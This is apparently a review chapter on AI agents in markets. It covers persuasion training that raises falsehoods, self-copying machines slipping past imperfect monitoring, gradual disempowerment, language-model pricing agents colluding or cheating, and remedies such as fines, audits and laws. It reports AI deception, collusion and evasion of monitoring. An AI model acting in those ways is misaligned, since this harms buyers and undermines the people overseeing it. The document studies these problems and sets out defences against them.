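El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over a simulated audience. The title is their term for competitive success that makes models less aligned. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different life stories, who compared two messages at a time, explained their thoughts and picked one.

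The first training method made the model more likely to write the messages that the majority preferred, and the second also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. El and Zou then had the trained models write messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and GPT-4o checked the messages for falsehoods and other harms. The table gives results for the second method. An untrained model would win 50 per cent of comparisons against itself.

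| Task and model | Wins against untrained version (%) | Type of falsehood | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0 | Disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9 | Disinformation | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5 | Disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 |
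| Social media, Llama | 52.4 | Disinformation | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more in posts. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone.

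The sales result is much weaker than El and Zou's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 per cent rise is about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o scored the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it counted 26 as deceptive both before and after training. The increase in false social media posts by Qwen, from about 17 to 49 in 1,024, is much harder to attribute to chance.

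The models also won most of their extra customers without falsehoods. Even if Llama's three additional deceptive pitches had gone from winning half of their comparisons to winning all of them, its win rate would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points, and it rose by 5.9. By the same calculation, falsehoods explain at most about a fifth of the gain for Qwen's social media posts. Something else, perhaps style, accounted for the rest. A developer could therefore have removed the false messages and kept most of the benefit, so the "bargain" involved less of a trade-off between honesty and success. The trade-off might be larger if stronger models or longer training left fewer honest ways to improve.

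The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits like age, education and income. The trained models still won, and misrepresentation and populism rose by nearly a fifth on average, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. When real people compared Llama's sales pitches, they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, almost the same as in the simulation. This shows that the persuasion works on people, but not how they would react after buying a watch case and finding that it was not silicone. As El and Zou acknowledge, real users can check claims and penalise fabrications.

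Even a small gain can start a race, because it comes at a rival's expense. If two sellers train their models in the same way, each again wins half of the comparisons, but any falsehoods added by the training remain. A seller that stopped training this way would lose customers to the other.

Bargaining agents could end up in a similar race. Hadfield and Koh point out that owners' freedom to choose their agents' preferences could destroy the gains from trade. Suppose two owners bargain over £10. Two flexible agents split it equally, a stubborn agent gets £8 from a flexible one, and two stubborn agents reach no deal. In the symmetric equilibrium, each owner sends a stubborn agent 60 per cent of the time. Then 36 per cent of deals fail and each owner averages £3.20 instead of £5, even though every agent does what its owner asked.

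### Machines that make machines

Selection could also favour models that spread themselves, like the mutant machines mentioned earlier, which copy themselves until nothing is left for people to consume. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) show how this happens. Each firm in their model runs one machine on electricity, which is in fixed supply. A machine first makes up to h copies of itself, including its software, and uses its remaining capacity to make consumer goods. Each machine must be replaced after use, so the efficient machine makes exactly one copy. Occasionally, a copying error produces a mutant that makes slightly more copies.

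If buyers can read a machine's software perfectly, the market can contain the mutants. Their copies sell for very little, so firms give them less electricity and they die out. But suppose buyers see only an imperfect reading of how many copies a machine's producer made, with an error of at most a in either direction. An efficient producer can never generate a reading above 1 + a, so such a reading exposes a mutant. Let G(x) be the probability that the error is at most x. Even if buyers scrap every copy whose reading exposes it, each mutant leaves on average

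h · G(1 + a − h)

surviving copies.

For example, suppose the error is at most 0.1, with larger errors steadily rarer (a triangular distribution). A mutant that makes 1.05 copies escapes detection 87.5 per cent of the time and leaves 0.92 survivors on average, so it dies out. A mutant that makes 1.01 copies escapes 99.5 per cent of the time and leaves 1.005, so it spreads. If readings are more accurate, mutants can still spread, but they have to make fewer extra copies. Ely and Szentes prove that in the only stable equilibrium, machines make only machines.

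They conclude that any departure from perfect transparency leads to this outcome, but the proof also assumes, reasonably, that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero as errors approach their maximum size. Buyers then almost never detect a slight excess. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the mutant with 1.01 copies would get caught 5 per cent of the time and leave only 0.96 survivors. Strict buyers could then keep mutants out and prevent the catastrophe, even with imperfect readings.

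People in the model also cannot rewrite the machines' software. Electricity is free in the final equilibrium because nobody can make anything valuable with it, so a firm that could build even one machine known to be efficient would profit from selling consumer goods. Today's developers do retrain and replace their models, so the result is best read as a warning about an economy in which developers can no longer do this.

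### Safety standards and new firms

If buyers cannot monitor safety, public pressure might still push developers to make their models safer, though it may fall mostly on large, well-known companies. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024), by Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, models a market where an established company has to meet a safety limit and a new one may not have to.

Each company decides how much of its training data should teach performance and how much should teach safety, and the two conflict. Let L be the loss on one goal when a model trains entirely for the other, and τ the highest safety loss that the public will accept. An established company with unlimited data then has a performance loss of

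(√L − √τ)²

whenever τ is below L. If L is 1 and τ is 0.49, its performance loss is 0.09. If the public becomes stricter and τ falls to 0.25, the performance loss rises to 0.25.

A new company without a safety limit can train for performance alone, so it needs only enough data to beat the established company's performance. Suppose its loss after training on n thousand examples is 1/√n. It would then need about 123,000 examples to match the established company under the looser limit, but only 16,000 under the stricter one. The stricter limit makes the established company's model safer but makes it easier for a less safe rival to enter.

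The effect depends on how many customers switch. The new company's model, trained with no regard for safety, has a safety loss of about 1. If the company had no customers before the change and wins a market share of x afterwards, the average safety loss across the market goes from 0.49 to 0.25(1 − x) + x. The market becomes less safe on average if x is above 32 per cent. Lower barriers to entry may still benefit customers in other ways. The new company would lose its advantage if it faced the same limit.

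### Who keeps influence over the economy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the concern about competition from firms to whole societies. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI takes over that work, competition could push each institution to rely on people less and so respond to them less. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power or deceives anyone.

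One reply is that people have influence for reasons other than their work. Pensioners do not work, but they vote and own property, and governments take care not to anger them. If people own AI systems that serve them well, they could use those systems to protect their interests. Competition would then raise output without taking control away from anybody.

Ely and Szentes's model shows a weakness in this reply. Consumers in the model own all the firms and all the electricity, but both become worthless once nobody can tell which machines would produce something for people. Ownership protects people only if they can monitor what they own. Pensioners' rights also depend on courts and officials, and AI might perform many of their tasks too. But neither the model nor the broader argument establishes how likely this loss of control is, since both assume that people notice the problem too late or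 cannot act on it. Firms and governments have strong reasons to act earlier, at least where they can see the loss.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues (2025), distinguishes three kinds of failure. Agents with the same goals may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may cooperate when people need them to compete. These failures call for different responses, because helping agents to coordinate can also help them to collude. The classification is useful for deciding what to test, but it does not show how often each failure would occur or whether competition would make it more common.

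### Testing one model at a time

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made what is now called the Lucas critique, arguing that past relationships in economic data are a poor guide to the effects of new policies, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. For example, past data may show that unemployment is lower when inflation is higher. But if a government raises inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms come to expect the higher prices and adjust wages accordingly, and unemployment may not fall.

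The same applies to tests of AI models. Suppose half of all phone cases are waterproof. Buyers will pay £30 for a waterproof case and £10 for an ordinary one, but they cannot tell them apart before buying. At first, only sellers of waterproof cases claim that theirs are waterproof, so buyers believe the claim. A developer tests a model that claims every case is waterproof, and finds that it raises the price of an ordinary case from £10 to £30. The test is accurate for one seller in a market where buyers trust the claim.

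If every seller then adopts the model, buyers can no longer learn anything from the claim, so they pay the average value of £20 for any case. The price of an ordinary case rises by half as much as the test predicted. Sellers of waterproof cases lose £10 each, and the average price stays at £20. The test would also not have measured the harm to buyers who need a waterproof case and can no longer find one.

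The same critique applies to pessimistic tests. When buyers are trusting, an honest model appears to have no advantage over one that lies. But once buyers have learned to distrust ordinary claims, a seller of waterproof cases could charge £10 more by switching to a model that buyers know is honest. The reward for honesty then depends on whether buyers can identify the honest model, which researchers cannot learn by testing the model alone.

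A better test would hold the model fixed and let everyone around it adapt. Rival sellers would learn to undercut it, buyers would learn which of its claims to believe, and fraudsters would look for its weaknesses. Braverman and colleagues' no-regret bidder, for example, does well against any fixed price but overpays a seller who knows how it learns. Hadfield and Koh note that few evaluations of agents in multi-agent settings exist so far. Even a good evaluation can reveal only the weaknesses that its simulated rivals find, and real rivals have more time and more money at stake.

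## Rules and market designs that change the outcome

If realistic tests show that a market of learning agents will end in high prices or widespread fraud, retraining one agent often does little good. The others still follow their incentives, and the retrained agent may lose money. If every agent already does what pays best, a better outcome requires changing their payoffs, their information or the strategies open to them.

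### A toll on the short road

On Pigou's short road, an extra driver delays the others by a total of x hours, where x is the share of drivers already there. At the best split, this delay is half an hour. Suppose everyone values an hour at £12 and the town charges a £6 toll on the short road, equal to the value of that delay. Taking the short road is then equivalent to spending x hours plus half an hour, while the wide road still takes one hour. The two are equal when x is one half, so apps that include the toll when comparing routes produce the best split while still serving only their own users. The average trip falls from 60 minutes to 45.

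Drivers gain nothing from the toll itself, because those on the short road save half an hour but pay a toll equal to the value of that time. The whole gain is the toll revenue, which averages £3 per driver, so drivers benefit only if the town returns the money or spends it on them. The town also needs current information to set the toll. If roadworks slow the wide road to an hour and a half, the right toll rises to £9.

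Asking half the drivers to take the wide road would not work, because anyone who ignored the request would save half an hour. Telling pricing agents not to collude could fail for the same reason, so it matters whether experiments compare a new rule with a plain instruction.

### Rewarding sellers that cut prices

An online marketplace can change sellers' payoffs by choosing which products customers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies two rules for making this choice. The simple rule shows customers only the cheapest sellers. The dynamic rule shows one seller, which keeps its place as long as it does not raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin.

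The dynamic rule makes it hard to punish a seller for cutting its price. In the two-seller market of the Q-learning experiments, each unit costs 1. If the margin were 0.30, sellers that colluded by taking turns in the single place would charge about 1.80 and earn an average of 0.276 each per period. A seller that instead took the place and charged 1.30 would earn 0.283 in every period, because its rival could displace it only by charging less than 1.00 and selling at a loss. Each seller therefore prefers seizing the place to colluding, and in theory their competition for it drives the price down to cost, however patient they are.

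In Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest's 2020 draft of the same title, the simple rule lowered Q-learners' prices by 7 per cent. Consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, also fell by about 7 per cent, because buyers had lost one of two products. Under the demand formula, the price would have had to fall by about 10 per cent to make up for that loss. The dynamic rule worked best when it applied to 96 per cent of customers and the rest saw both products. Prices then fell by 18 per cent and consumer surplus rose by 25 per cent. When the products were closer substitutes, the loss of variety mattered less, and surplus rose by up to 35 per cent under the simple rule and 75 per cent under the dynamic one.

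These gains depend on what the sellers' programs can learn. When the dynamic rule applied to all customers, much of the benefit disappeared. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a seller without the place then sells nothing at a wide range of prices, so it cannot learn which price would be better. Sellers whose programs kept track of who held the place competed harder, and surplus rose by as much as 50 per cent. With three sellers and the original programs, the best gain was 13 per cent. The study did not compare the rules with written instructions, because Q-learners cannot read.

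The dynamic rule also favours the incumbent seller. If the incumbent charges 1.20, a newcomer whose costs are 5 per cent lower, at 0.95, cannot profitably undercut it by more than 0.30. A marketplace may have little reason to adopt the rule. In the 2020 simulations of the market with more distinct products, a platform that took a share of sales revenue would have needed 2 per cent more visitors to break even for every 1 per cent rise in consumer surplus. The *Supplement to “Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms”* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) shows that steering can raise the platform's payoff under other fees and costs, but reduces it if the platform cares only about its share of revenue and sellers' costs are close to zero.

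Platforms can also harm consumers by changing what sellers know. In simulations by Hickok (2024), a platform used its private information about demand to recommend prices to algorithmic sellers, and average consumer surplus fell by 31 per cent.

### Fines for dividing a market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested fines on language-model agents. Two firms repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce, as in the earlier experiment where agents divided the market between them. A public document called a governance graph listed the standings a firm could have (active, warned, fined or suspended) and the evidence that would move it from one to another. Ordinary software monitored quantities and market shares and applied the penalties. Fines began at 35 per cent of a round's profit and rose to 100 per cent, and firms could regain good standing.

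A penalty deters collusion only if its size times the probability that it is applied is at least the profit from colluding. If dividing the market adds $100 of profit a round and the software penalizes it a quarter of the time, the penalties must average at least $400 each.

In one condition of this experiment, the firms' prompts prohibited collusion and market division, with no enforcement. Each condition had 90 runs, spread over six pairings of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Collusion scores ran from 0 to 4.

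| Condition | Average score | Runs with the most severe score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0 |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44.4 |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 5.6 |

The prohibition lowered the average score from 3.20 to 2.40 for two copies of Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. The governance graph lowered the score for all six pairings. At least one sanction was imposed in 81 of the 90 runs, and the firms received 427 fines in total, so the graph did not work by threat alone. The firms also got a notice every round about what the software was monitoring. A condition with the notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

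A larger problem is that the score measures how unevenly the firms divide production, not what buyers pay. In the original experiment, each good cost one firm 40 to make and the other 50, and its price was 100 minus half the total quantity. At the Nash equilibrium, the lower-cost firm makes about 47 units of each good, the other makes about 27, and the price is 63.3. If both firms cut every quantity by a fifth, the price rises to 70.7 and each earns about 10 per cent more, but the score stays at 0 because the shares have not changed. The firms in the experiment often settled near 80 units and 5, which scores as severe collusion even though the price is 57.5, below the Nash price. The governance graph clearly changed the firms' behaviour, but the scores do not show that buyers gained.

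### Warnings, damages and a new competitor

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* measured prices directly in Fish and colleagues' market, using two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents and the prompt that had produced the higher prices. It tried three remedies. The first warned the agents in their prompt that the market was monitored. The second subtracted expected damages from a seller's profits, based on how far above the Nash price it had charged and for how long. The agents were not told about this rule and saw only the lower profits. The third added a competitor that chose its price at random around the old Nash price of 1.47.

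With no remedy, the average price was 1.73, 57 per cent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The warning reduced the price to 1.58, 24 per cent of the way, and the damages reduced it to 1.51, 8 per cent of the way. With the random competitor, the price fell to 1.33, below the new Nash price of about 1.38.

The warning therefore removed more than half of the excess, whereas the written prohibition in the quantity-setting market had almost no effect on average. The treatments differ, since a warning about monitoring suggests that someone may act on what they see. The number of runs also differed, and the warning experiment had only seven per condition. But the result counts against the general claim that words in a prompt cannot restrain these agents, and it fits Fish and colleagues' finding that a remark about undercutting lowered prices. However, the firm writes the prompt,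 so a firm that profits from high prices can remove the warning.

Damages would be harder to evade, but a regulator would need to know the Nash price, which depends on costs and demand. Adding a new competitor doesn't require that estimate, but someone has to run it as a real business, and any third seller would have some of the same effect on prices.

### Removing the chance to cheat

Markets can fail through theft as well as price-fixing. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market with 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods but benefited only from the other two, so it had to barter. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 agents that always cheated.

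The study compared seven mechanisms with a baseline in which agents could only talk to one another. The table shows the average honest agent's total benefit minus production costs.

| Mechanism | Total benefit |
|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | 1,556 |
| Agents choose their trading partners | 1,352 |
| Warnings, fines and suspension | 1,288 |
| Talk only | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 1,130 |
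| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 685 |

If both sides of a trade chose to use the mediator, it exchanged the goods and neither side could cheat. It charged no fee, so an honest agent lost nothing by using it. Contracts offered similar protection in principle, but agents had to propose, review and sign each one. They completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the baseline.

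Private punishment may have done poorly because spending 1 to punish someone destroyed another 3. Ng and Shen instead attribute the poor result to agents leaving punishment to others, but agents that declined to punish should have done about as well as in the baseline, not half as well.

Each condition had only one run, so the order of the mechanisms in the middle of the table may be due to chance. When the researchers later tried more devious cheats, the market with a mediator survived, though the benefit varied considerably between runs. No condition simply told agents not to cheat, and every prompt said that they had no obligation to cooperate. A mediator that prevents theft would not necessarily prevent collusion, because it would guarantee delivery just as reliably at a price set by a cartel.

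### Judging a program by its behaviour

Regulators could also restrict the pricing programs themselves. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), Harrington argues for banning certain pricing algorithms outright. Courts look for communication between firms because they cannot observe a manager's strategy, but investigators can inspect a program's strategy. They could read the code, or feed the program invented price histories and see whether it punishes a rival for cutting its price. Harrington proposes deciding what to ban by simulating markets, identifying features of the programs that produce high prices, and checking that a ban on those features would not prevent useful pricing.

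The investigator would need the program in the state the firm used. For a language-model agent, this includes the prompt, the agent's notes and the surrounding software, since all can affect its prices. A ban on punishment would not cover high prices that don't depend on punishment, such as those of sellers that have stopped trying lower prices. The forced price cuts in the Q-learning experiments also show that a program can appear to punish a rival without following a strategy that would deter the rival from cutting prices.

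*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical audit of a seller's data instead. The audit is based on regret, so investigators do not have to interpret the code. In the earlier example, two sellers with no costs each sell 12 − 2p + r units a week, where p is the seller's own price and r is the rival's. At the cartel price of £6, each earns £36 a week. If one had charged £4.50 while the other stayed at £6, it would have earned £40.50. Each seller's regret is the profit it missed, £4.50 a week. At the Nash price of £4, neither seller has any regret.

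The auditor needs to know what the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge, so an honest firm may have to experiment with other prices to pass. A competing seller whose units cost £3 would also choose £6, so a colluding seller could pass by overstating its costs. Changes in demand can expose the lie. If demand rises so that each seller sells 16 − 2p + r units, the cartel price becomes £8, which a competing seller would choose only if its units cost £4 rather than £3.

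An audit of this kind can also fail a firm that isn't responsible for the high prices. In the earlier example, seller B's program always charged 20p less than seller A, and A responded by charging £5.90. The audit would fail A because, with B's price held fixed at £5.70, A would have earned £4.35 more by charging about £4.43. But B would have lowered its price too, so £5.90 was A's best response to B's rule. The audit detects that prices are too high for ordinary competition, but not which firm is responsible. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' results imply that auditing only one seller is not enough.

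### What the law prohibits

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, not high prices as such. Firms that independently decide to follow one another's prices do not break the law, even if customers pay what a cartel would charge. British and European law also covers "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination, but this still requires some contact between the firms. Two pricing programs that separately learn to stop undercutting each other may therefore harm customers without anyone making an illegal agreement. Johnson and colleagues note that Harrington asks whether the law should instead define collusion as high prices supported by rewards and punishments.

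California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325 covers methods used by two or more firms that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits firms from using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the method's recommended prices. It also makes it easier for plaintiffs to start a case without detailed evidence ruling out that the firms made their decisions independently.

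New York's law covers only rented homes, but it goes further by prohibiting landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that collects and analyses several landlords' data. A landlord can therefore break the law without speaking to a competitor. Both laws address shared software like RealPage's, but neither clearly covers sellers whose separate programs learn from public prices alone, as in most of the simulations.

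### Identity and separate markets

All of these rules require someone to know whose agent did what. A register linking each agent to a principal would be one answer to Hadfield and Koh's question about responsibility for agents' contracts. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) propose more extensive infrastructure. As Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise it, agents would have permanent, unforgeable cryptographic identities, tamper-proof activity records, and contracts that software could check.

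Permanent identities would have stopped the dishonest principal in the simulated used-car market from replacing poorly rated accounts with new ones. A register of these identities that also recorded which model each agent used would give competition authorities the census of pricing software that Clark and Ershov wanted. The register would not prevent registered agents from colluding, and registration fees or deposits could keep out the new competitors that bring prices down.

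A public record of every transaction carries another risk, because it would give sellers the kind of full price history that helped Bichler and colleagues' agents avoid competing. Regulators could avoid this by keeping the detailed records to themselves, but that would make it harder for buyers to check a seller's past.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose that agents trade in markets partly or wholly separated from the human economy, so that a failure in one does less damage outside it. An agent in a wholly separate market couldn't order someone's dinner, so most practical versions would allow some money and goods to cross. Limiting each agent's spending may not be enough. If 10,000 shopping agents could each spend £1,000 a day and all made the same mistake, they could misspend £10 million in a day. A limit on the total spending of agents that run the same model would contain such a mistake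 better, but it would also block useful purchases on busy days, and someone would have to decide which models count as the same.
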